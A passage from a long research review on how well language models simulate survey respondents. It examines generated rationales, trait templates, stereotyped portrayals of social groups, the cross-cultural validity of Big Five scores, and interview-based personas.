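where Y is the answer to predict and I measures how much the items after the semicolon reveal about it. Any improvement must come from the model making better use of what it already had. Spelling out a possible link between two opinions might help it do that, whether or not the person ever made the link. The timing seems to matter, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step about the new question didn't help (49.2%). *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

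Models are also easily swayed by reasons. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to rate how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without an argument written by GPT-4o. Although the arguments contained no new evidence, supporting arguments raised the ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points and of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03. A rationale can evidently push a model towards an answer without being true, which helps only if the answer is right.

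A predictive reason improves guesses about a person's other answers, a stated reason is what the person would say if asked, and a true reason is what led the person to the judgement. PB&J tests only whether reasons are predictive, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

Many of the reasons may well be false, at least in what they claim about a person's traits and beliefs. *PrimeX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025), a follow-up by three of the PB&J researchers, tested a similar question. It measured the world beliefs of 858 Americans on scales from 0 to 5 and had a model guess them from people's demographics and opinions. The model's mean squared errors were 0.56 for belief in a good world, 1.13 for safe, 1.46 for alive and 0.61 for enticing. Guessing the average for everyone would give errors of about 0.46, 0.81, 1.21 and 0.56, the variances of the scores. So when a model infers that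 somebody has a "high Safe World Belief", it does worse on average than if it assumed that everyone is typical. Training on other respondents' data reduced the error for "safe" to 0.69, but didn't clearly improve on guessing the average for the other three.

Guesses about the Big Five have the same problem. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) compared 46 people's measured scores with a model's estimates from descriptions of them. The model's average error was 0.945, compared with 0.836 for using published averages, and its estimates tended to be higher for people whose measured scores were lower. The sample is small, but such errors matter because a rationale that starts "because I am conscientious" is wrong if the person isn't conscientious.

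Human reviewers can't tell whether a reason is true by reading it. In *Persona-E²* (2026), five trained reviewers compared three GPT-5.1 explanations for emotional reactions to events, generated from prompts with Big Five scores, Myers-Briggs personality types or no personality. They chose the Big Five version in 69% to 79% of cases. They judged the explanations on consistency, plausibility and specificity, but an explanation can have all three without being anyone's actual reason.

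*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) added a check that PB&J lacks. Its system fills a template from a person's answers to privacy surveys, tests whether a model using the resulting persona can reproduce those answers, and rewrites the parts that cause errors. The personas predicted up to 87% of people's decisions about what data a smart assistant may share. In the main comparison, which used a basic template without a privacy theory, they were about as accurate for individuals as the raw survey answers, and much shorter.

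This check removes explanations that contradict what the person has said, but the system still chooses among the rest by how well they predict. One template describes a person who weighs risks against benefits, and another describes a person whose biases and emotions override such weighing. The system can write both about the same person and keep whichever predicts better on a few test questions. This is a sensible way to choose a predictor, but it gives weak evidence about how the person decides.

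### Later tests with people's own reasons

*PrimeX* also includes a larger version of the pilot. Respondents answered 30 opinion questions and explained nine of their answers, drawing on anything from their personal history to their values. GPT-4o then predicted the other 21 answers for 428 of them. It was 45.2% accurate when given demographics and the nine known answers. Adding people's own explanations raised this to 48.1%, and adding generated ones raised it to 46.3%. The generated explanations gave about 40% of the gain from people's own, even though they came from a version of GPT-4o that Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues had trained on other respondents' explanations. That version used no theory-based template, so this isn't a direct retest of PB&J, but it suggests that the pilot, where generated reasons came close to human ones, somewhat overstated the value of generated reasons.

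The benefit mostly disappeared when the explained opinions and the new questions were about different topics. People's own explanations raised accuracy only from 39.8% to 40.2%, although each persona included just three explanations. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop. They used a chatbot to interview 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. The chatbot drew a causal graph of each person's beliefs instead of filling in a fixed template. GPT-4o correctly inferred 74.7% of people's views about what makes them support or oppose a policy when given each person's interview on the same topic, but only 58.6% when given their interview on another topic.

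People's reasons seem to help predict their other answers mainly by mentioning something relevant to the next question, not by revealing a general way of thinking, which should help across topics. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues measured how much each explanation improved the prediction of the person's other answers. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful and closer in wording to the test questions. A model rated the least useful explanations as revealing more about the person's worldview than the most useful ones.

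### Explaining a known answer or guessing an unknown one

All of these methods except the one that guesses traits start from answers a real person gave, which makes the task much easier. If a respondent has said she worries about climate change, a model can rule out every reason that would have made her indifferent. It may still choose the wrong reason, but that reason leads to a view she holds.

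A persona built from sampled traits has no known answer that could rule out a wrong reason, so the model has to guess the reason before there is a choice to explain. PB&J's results therefore don't support templates that a program fills from random scores.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested the harder task on real people. They asked 94 Indian women to rate how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreen concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and to explain each rating in writing. A language model that didn't see the ratings coded each explanation for seven reasons, such as price, trust in the evidence and skin feel, giving each reason +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if it played no part.

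The researchers then trained a simple statistical program to predict the ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average when it used the product details and the women's demographics, personality answers and sunscreen habits, and by 0.625 when it also used the coded reasons. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings and might partly have been justifying them.

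Next, a model from the GPT-5 family had to guess the reasons from the same background information, without seeing any of a woman's ratings or explanations. On 30 cases chosen for their difficulty, the program's average error depended on which reasons it received:

| Reasons given to the program | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Real reasons shuffled among cases | 1.85 |
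| Guessed by the model | 2.28 |

The guessed reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than someone else's real reasons. The model found 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were among theirs. It mostly repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, which is a reason not to buy a botanical sunscreen. In a case like hers, the model may list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy, because the advertisement does.

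This is a small test of one product, on cases picked because they were hard. Pandey and Jajoo also trained the statistical program on human reasons, so its output will be less reliable when a model lists too many reasons. Still, this test is the closest of these to what a trait-sampled persona has to do, and a recent model failed it even with real personality answers to work from.

### Don't people invent their reasons too?

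People's own reasons may be a poor standard, because people often don't know why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

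Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why anyone would act that way. Language models are trained on text containing many such theories, which would explain why their rationales sound right.

In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

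So people's stated reasons may not be their true ones, and the human-written reasons in *PB&J*'s pilot and in *PrimeX* don't prove what caused anyone's opinions. But unlike generated reasons, they contain information that the persona lacked, as the better predictions in *PrimeX* suggest. One respondent in the pilot thought medical treatments were worth their cost because the radio host Garrison Keillor had kept entertaining the respondent for another twenty years after receiving a new heart valve. That may not be the real cause of the opinion, but it is a detail about the respondent that no template would have produced.

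Reasons that people make up can also become their real reasons. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to a political survey. Many participants accepted the false answers as their own, and their attitudes then shifted towards those answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who also had to argue for the false answer, and it was still present a week later. A reason that a model makes up about someone stays in the prompt, so it can't affect what that person says next.

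### How one template makes different people reason alike

A template has to explain every judgement in a small set of terms, so the world-beliefs template attributed the same belief to two people with opposite opinions of medical treatment and unrelated reasons for them. It explained the approving view by a belief in a safe world, where people cooperate to keep everyone well. The other respondent, whose own reason was overpriced medical care, said that treatments often create as many problems as they solve. The template explained this by a belief in a safe world too, adding that progress can be a double-edged sword.

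The limit is even tighter for sampled traits. There are only 32 high/low profiles, so a template that turns a profile directly into a reason can produce at most 32 reasons for a given choice. A model can word each reason in many ways, but ten thousand personas would still have no more than 32 reasons among them.

Joshi and colleagues measured repetition in their generated reasons by counting recurring two-word phrases. Among reasons written for the same person, free-form reasons had the lowest repetition score, 4.15, and world-beliefs reasons had the highest, 4.83. The other templates fell in between.

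Models repeat themselves even without a template, so templates aren't the only cause. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers typically mentioned four themes, covering most of the obvious points, while the humans' mentioned only one. Yet the models' answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, against 0.347 for the humans'. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) also found that simulated people's justifications were repetitive and often read like impersonal guidelines.

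These comparisons concern wording and themes. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked for sameness in the pattern of answers. They built 14,000 personas from the records of real respondents in 28 European countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each one. Then they calculated how many independent patterns the answers contained, using a measure called the participation ratio:

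(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one pattern. It equals 15 if the answers to the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. The human answers scored 9.7, Gemini's 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3. Careless answers make people look more varied than they are, so the real gap may be smaller.

The models also relied on fewer facts about the person. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition or security, accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, but only about a third in people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence, which is much like what a rationale template instructs a model to do. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from the persona, the second most influential became the most influential in 13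 of the 15 questions.

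## What do culture, class and upbringing add that such a persona leaves out?

A builder could respond to these findings by adding attributes such as class, religion or country of birth to the persona. These all affect what people think and do, but the best-known theories of how they do so depend on details that a one-word attribute leaves out, such as how old a person was when something happened and what their life had been like before.

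### How a life shapes judgement

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people absorb a lasting set of dispositions, which he called a habitus, from the conditions in which they grow up. Children learn what their family can afford, which places are "not for the likes of us" and how to talk to a bank manager, mostly without being taught. As adults they use what they learned to judge new situations, usually without thinking about it. When Bourdieu's interviewers showed people a photograph of an old woman's hands, a manual worker remarked that they were badly deformed and that she must have worked hard. An engineer called the picture a symbol of toil and thought of an old servant in Flaubert.

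Bourdieu looked at how much money and education people had overall, whether they had mainly one or the other, and whether they or their families had risen or fallen, rather than ranking them on a single scale from low to high. He also thought that a habitus outlasts the conditions that formed it, so someone who grew up short of money may stay careful with it even when they have plenty.

The American sociologist Glen Elder studied how the Depression affected children of different ages. His *Children of the Great Depression* (1974) followed 167 children born in Oakland, California, in 1920 and 1921. In families that lost a large part of their income, boys often took paid jobs and girls took over housework, and many of them became self-reliant. Elder later compared them with children from nearby Berkeley who were about eight years younger. In the Berkeley group, boys from hard-hit families became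 less hopeful and less confident teenagers than boys whose families were hit less hard. They had been too young to help and depended entirely on parents under strain. In his life-course approach, Elder therefore examines when an event happened in someone's life, in what period and place, and how it affected the people around them.

The important years for political attitudes seem to come later. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1989 that Americans' attitudes were most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much more stable afterwards. In *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), the economists Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo found that Americans whose home region had been in recession when they were 18 to 25 were more likely to put success down to luck and to want the government to redistribute income.

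Some knowledge also comes only from living through something. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can fully know what it is like to become a parent, for example, before becoming one. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (Yun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raises a related problem with simulated patients for health-coaching software. A model can say that a patient sleeps poorly, but if the patient has no history, the reasons may be missing. A simulation only needs to predict what an insomniac would say, not know what insomnia feels like, so this kind of knowledge matters when it changes people's answers in ways the model's training text doesn't record.

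People who share an upbringing can still have different personalities. Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels reviewed twin and adoption studies in 1987 and concluded that growing up in the same home does very little to make siblings' personalities similar, beyond the effect of their shared genes. Petra's younger brother might have lost the same house but remember the loss as an adventure.

### What the words "working class" leave out

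Suppose Joan and Petra, the two payroll clerks with the job offer, both call themselves working class. If the builder adds "working class" to both personas, the model still has no way to tell the two women apart.

For Bourdieu, Petra and Joan reached the same job by different routes, because Petra's family moved down in class and Joan's didn't. For Elder, it would matter that Petra was eleven at the time, old enough to understand the letters from the bank and perhaps to look after her brother while her parents worked. She also knows from experience how quickly a family that misses a payment can be locked out of its home. Both women are 36, so they turned 18 around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. If the main employer in Petra's town closed that year and the one in Joan's didn't, they may now disagree about how far anyone can trust an employer.

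A more specific label, such as "lost the family home in childhood", would distinguish the two women, but it wouldn't show how Petra interpreted the loss.

### Do the Big Five fit everybody?

Culture and schooling may also affect whether trait scores mean the same thing everywhere. Psychologists have found the five-trait pattern in more than 50 societies, but mostly among students and other educated city dwellers. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) looked for this pattern among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and grow crops in the Bolivian Amazon. Only a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, so an interviewer read 43 questionnaire items aloud, in Tsimane, to 632 adults from 28 villages.

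If the Big Five applied, answers about the same trait would rise and fall together, as they do in the United States. The researchers measured the match with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two samples group the items in the same way. A good match is usually 0.90 or higher, but the Tsimane averaged 0.62, and the figure was 0.56 when 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves. Schooling and fluency in Spanish didn't improve the match, and neither did correcting for people's tendency to agree with whatever they hear. Leaving out the negatively worded items raised the coefficient to 0.76, so some of the mismatch probably came from the questionnaire.

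Gurven and colleagues found two broad traits instead, roughly sociable helpfulness and hard work. "Reserved" and "talkative" went together, probably because the Tsimane took "reserved" to mean that someone doesn't boast. A language model given a Tsimane persona described as "reserved" would probably write a quiet person, but the villagers may have meant a modest person who talks well.

Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018) interpreted the finding differently in *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* They reanalysed the Tsimane data with two of the original researchers and argued for a single general factor of social effectiveness. The Tsimane are also only one small society. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a study of large samples from 19 countries in which a short questionnaire recovered the five traits in every country, although its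 reliability was strongly correlated with national levels of education.

*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) analysed 29 face-to-face surveys with 94,751 respondents in 23 low- and middle-income countries. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. On a standard set of 15 questions, the average match with the American pattern was 0.73, compared with 0.90 among volunteers from 14 of the countries who took the same test on a website.

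Laajaj and colleagues therefore doubt that culture is the main cause. They suspect that respondents understood the questions poorly, tended to agree with statements and were influenced by the interviewers. When they assigned interviewers at random, differences between interviewers explained 9% of the variation in trait answers in Kenya and 3% in Colombia.

Their comparison doesn't fully rule out culture as an explanation, though. The website's visitors had chosen to take a personality test in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, and 81% had a college education, against 25% in the main set of surveys. They live in the same countries as the survey respondents but may have quite different ways of life. But restricting the surveys to people with some college education didn't improve the match, which suggests that the interview itself is a large part of the problem.

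Which explanation is right hardly matters to someone building personas. If the published data behind the sampled scores come from surveys like these, a "conscientiousness" score may partly measure how agreeable the respondent was to the interviewer. In 10 of 14 countries Laajaj and colleagues examined, conscientiousness didn't significantly predict income, although it often does in American research.

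### How models portray social groups

When a persona does include a social label, the model has to infer what the label implies. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B) answered the same questions in each identity, usually 100 times.

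The researchers tested whether a model playing, say, a blind person was closer to blind people or to sighted people imitating them. They measured similarity in six ways, including shared phrases and closeness in meaning. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | What life is like in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
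|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | – | 27 |
| Woman | – | 26 |

When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began by explaining that it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write, so a text that mentions that somebody is blind or white is often by someone outside that group. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, since the identities hardly changed anyone's answers.

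All four models also gave less varied answers than real members of the group, on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, the two GPT models typically used only three in 100 attempts. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, but one human participant used both "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated.

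The explanation that Angelina Wang and colleagues give for this uniformity is less convincing. They attribute it to the way models learn to predict text, which they think rewards the most likely answer. But the standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is how often answer x occurs and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. This is smallest when q equals p. If 70% of a group write one thing and 30% another, a model that predicts 70/30 has a loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 95/5 has a loss of 0.93. The loss penalises a model for making the group too uniform. More plausible causes are the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which the researchers also suspect in the case of the GPT models, and a shortage of varied text about the group in the first place.

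Two simple changes helped a little. Giving the persona a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, made GPT-4's answers more varied, but on most measures it began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. When the aim was only to collect varied answers, short random personas (someone with a cat called George who likes chicken and rice) worked better than demographic labels in three of the four models.

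The researchers ran these models in 2023, but newer ones also make too much of labels. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 10 questions from an American social survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in 63 countries. For each question they calculated how much of the variation in answers a label explains:

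share explained = variance between groups ÷ total variance.

Americans' political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. Knowing that a real person is conservative therefore narrows the spread of likely answers by about 1%, compared with 43% in the most extreme simulation. Models overstated the importance of labels such as political leaning for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as strongly as the smallest. A company that used the simulated answers to choose which group to target with a product or message would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

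### Three classes in the World Values Survey

The same exaggeration appears when researchers compare social classes across many answers at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three equal groups of low, middle and high status, based on income, education, household finances and the class people said they belonged to. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then answered the survey as each respondent, using a profile of about 30 facts that included religion, occupation and the parents' countries of birth.

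The researchers treated each person's full set of answers as a point in space, so that people who answer alike lie close together. They then used the silhouette score to measure how far the three groups separate. For person i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of the same group, and b(i) the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) ÷ max{a(i), b(i)},

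and the silhouette score is the average of s(i) over everybody. A score near 1 means tight, separate clusters, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

Suppose a respondent's answers are on average 10 units from those of people in the same class and 9.8 units from those of people in the nearest other class. The score is (9.8 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.02. This was the average for the real respondents, so it was almost impossible to tell their class from their survey answers as a whole. The simulated respondents averaged 0.19, the score for someone 8.1 units from their own class and 10 from the nearest other class.

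That is still weak clustering by ordinary standards, and there are reasons to be cautious about the gap. The prompt listed the facts that defined the groups, so a statement of the simulated person's class came before each question. Real people also misread questions and tick boxes carelessly, which blurs the boundaries between groups. The test used only one small model, and Hexi Wang and colleagues present the result only as motivation for LifeMem, their system for giving simulated people a memory of dated life events. But the result agrees with what Chen, Zhu and Zheng found question by question in larger models.

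Asking a model not to stereotype doesn't solve the problem. Hexi Wang and colleagues added an instruction not to infer one attribute from another in their main experiment, which used three small models and 100 people from a long-running British survey. They measured the gap between the variety within simulated groups and the variety within real ones. With the instruction, the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.41 in Llama and from 0.36 to 0.39 in Ministral, and barely changed in Qwen.

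### Tests of cultural and income labels

Labels also lead models to add further labels. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models assign social class to people when given their race or gender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put 12% of Black people and 4% of white people in the lower class, but nobody of any other race. GPT-4o mini put none of the 500 men or 500 women in the upper class. This matters most for generated life stories, because the mistakes become part of the persona and every later answer can depend on them.

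Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that models stereotyped less and matched real opinions better when the prompt gave the demographics in an interview format or hinted at them through a name. That fits the earlier result with names like Darnell Pierre. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas still drew more stereotyped answers than others. A larger model didn't help here either, since the small OLMo 2 7B simulated groups best, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

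For people outside rich countries, a model may lack the local knowledge that everyone in a place shares, and adding a nationality to the prompt can't supply it. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared generated personas with real people in Bangladesh on culturally specific questions. Every model did much worse than the people. The human answers also got higher ratings on a scale of how believable and relatable a persona seems.

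### Recruiting people for their experience

Even accurate labels for real people may be a poor guide to their judgements. AI developers often hire people to mark hateful posts, and some try to recruit those with experience of the subject. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether such experience affects how people judge posts. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half with direct experience of the relevant subject (immigration, belonging to a minority religion, or gender and sexuality) and half without. Each person rated ten ambiguous posts for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

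Before rating the posts, 60 of the participants talked to a chatbot. They read a short story about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority religious holiday, and the chatbot asked them roughly five questions about how the story related to their own lives. It turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without talking to the chatbot first.

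Recruiting for experience made little difference to the ratings. People with direct experience felt that the posts had more to do with them (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but their harm ratings weren't significantly different from other people's. The conversation did change the ratings:

| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
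| Disagreement per post (entropy, in bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Written reasons that drew on the person's own position | 21% | 51% |

Entropy is 0 when everybody gives a post the same rating and 2.32 when all five ratings are equally common. The rise in entropy suggests that the conversation didn't just push everyone towards a harsher view. On posts about gender, the average rating hardly moved, from 2.94 to 2.88, while disagreement rose more than on any other subject, so some people must have become stricter and others more lenient. Some participants gave a post a low rating because they hadn't learned from their own lives to read it as hostile.

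People often drew on experience other than the kind they were recruited for. For instance, some who had no direct experience of the issues in the gender questions explained their ratings by their class or the region where they grew up. A form that recorded only gender and sexuality would not have included these details.

The experiment is small, and the researchers wrote the posts to be read differently by people with different backgrounds, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary posts. Participants who had just spent several minutes discussing their lives may also have felt they were supposed to find the posts harmful. Munir and colleagues think the rise in disagreement counts against this, but disagreement could also have risen if only some participants felt this way.

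The same person gives different answers depending on which experiences are in mind, which is awkward for persona builders. The chatbot could bring these experiences to mind because the participants had lived through them. A persona that contains only the word "immigrant" has no such experiences, so if a builder asks about its past, the model will make one up.

### Don't labels carry real information?

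Every simulation has to generalise, because nobody can write down a whole life. Bourdieu himself generalised about classes from a survey. Demographic labels are clearly better than nothing. In the British experiment, adding a demographic profile roughly halved the mismatch between Llama's distribution of answers and the real one, from 15.4 to 7.2 on a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Part of that gain arises simply because, with randomness switched off and no profile, every simulated person gives the same answer to a given question. But for some questions, such as the presidential votes that Hu and Collier analysed, facts of this kind are very informative.

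Chen, Zhu and Zheng provide good evidence for this view, although they criticize simulated respondents. They built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, no language model predicted individuals' answers better than the table did. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the comparison method. The demographic labels evidently contain usable information that the models use badly.

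If political leaning explains 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, a simulation should make almost the same best guess for a liberal and a conservative, and give both groups nearly the full range of opinions. These models treat labels quite differently. To correct this, the builder needs real data on how much each label matters for each question, and can't rely on the model's own associations with "conservative" or "working class".

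Some research questions don't need accurate individuals. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which identical agents with a simple preference about their neighbours end up in separate districts. We can learn from that model without knowing anything about the agents' upbringing. But Wu and colleagues add that many other social patterns appear only when agents differ from one another about as much as people do. A study of how a society becomes polarised would be flawed from the start if its agents' politics already determined what they thought of banks.

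## Does describing a person in more detail make the simulation more accurate?

"Working class" leaves out most of what matters about Petra, so one remedy is to describe her in more detail. A builder can interview Petra or give her a long questionnaire, or have a language model invent the detail. The two personas can be equally long and read equally well, but only the first adds information about Petra. Invented detail might still make a simulated crowd more varied, so the two kinds of detail need different tests.

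### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues tested simulations based on real people's detailed self-reports in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first posted in 2024. They reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 for a new version in November 2026.

Each of the 1,052 participants talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It followed the script of the American Voices Project, a large sociological interview study, and added its own follow-up questions. The interviewer asked participants to tell the story of their lives, and later asked about subjects such as arrests in the family. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two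 weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers had Opus 5.5 answer survey questions as each person, using different amounts of information about them. They always removed the question the model had to predict, and they dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview script. The table shows how often the model picked the person's exact answer.

| Information used | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
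|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were worth about one point more than giving everyone the same answer. Interviews and surveys were worth nine points more than demographics, and both together closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency:

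(72.8 − 60.4) ÷ (79.5 − 60.4) = 12.4 ÷ 19.1 ≈ 65%.

That figure probably slightly overstates the share of the gap closed, because a simulation could in principle beat 79.5%. For example, someone who says "agree" nine times out of ten will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that always predicts "agree" for that person will be right 90% of the time.

The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. This was the accuracy of the interview-based simulations divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. This ratio makes weak methods look good. In the new data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

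Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so the model was mostly using what people said and not how they said it. For about one survey question in ten, participants stated the answer outright in the interview, even though the researchers had removed the overlapping questions. For about another four in ten, the interview gave some basis for working the answer out. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Interviews did best on background, work, religion, class and well-being, and surveys did best on attitudes.

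Training helped further. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. With interviews and surveys, the trained model reached 75.2%, up from 69.0% without training. With only demographics, it reached 62.2%, so the interviews and surveys still added 13 points. But this method works only for questions that hundreds of other people have already answered.

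Predictions of personality scores also became more accurate. Simulations based on demographics had an average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average score. Those based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two occasions.

More detail didn't improve predictions in five games involving money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. The richer personas' choices also correlated less closely with the real ones, at 0.45 to 0.50 against 0.56 for demographics. The trained model had a lower error, 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone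 the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Three co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The researchers collected the data before either company existed but revised the study afterwards.

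### What happened to the group as a whole

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated people.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (distance from the real average, in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
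| Too little variety (standard deviation relative to real people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers (how far answers must move to match, in answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation between two questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension (variation along the main pattern) | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
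| Ideology predicting too much (average correlation with other attitudes) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Exaggerated experimental effects (size relative to the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Too much rationality in the games (pull towards the most profitable choice) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%. The trained model reduced the distortions by a median of 69.3% when given interviews and surveys, but by only 28% when given demographics.

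Whether half a distortion is tolerable depends on the use. A spread of 0.87 instead of 1 may be good enough for trying out a questionnaire. An effect that is 4.9 times too large is too inaccurate for planning an experiment. The number of participants needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (effect size)², so a researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. The simulations were better at ranking the five experiments by effect size than at estimating the sizes themselves. Simulated and real effect sizes correlated at 0.92, although five experiments are very few for a correlation. In the experiment where people showed no significant effect, the demographic personas showed one and the interview-based personas didn't.

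More detail also spread the errors more evenly across groups. The gap in accuracy on the General Social Survey between the best- and worst-predicted educational groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographics and 2.7 with interviews and surveys. The gap between political groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2. The only gap that grew was between people who attend religious services more and less often, from 2.7 to 3.9.

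### Digital twins on 164 new outcomes

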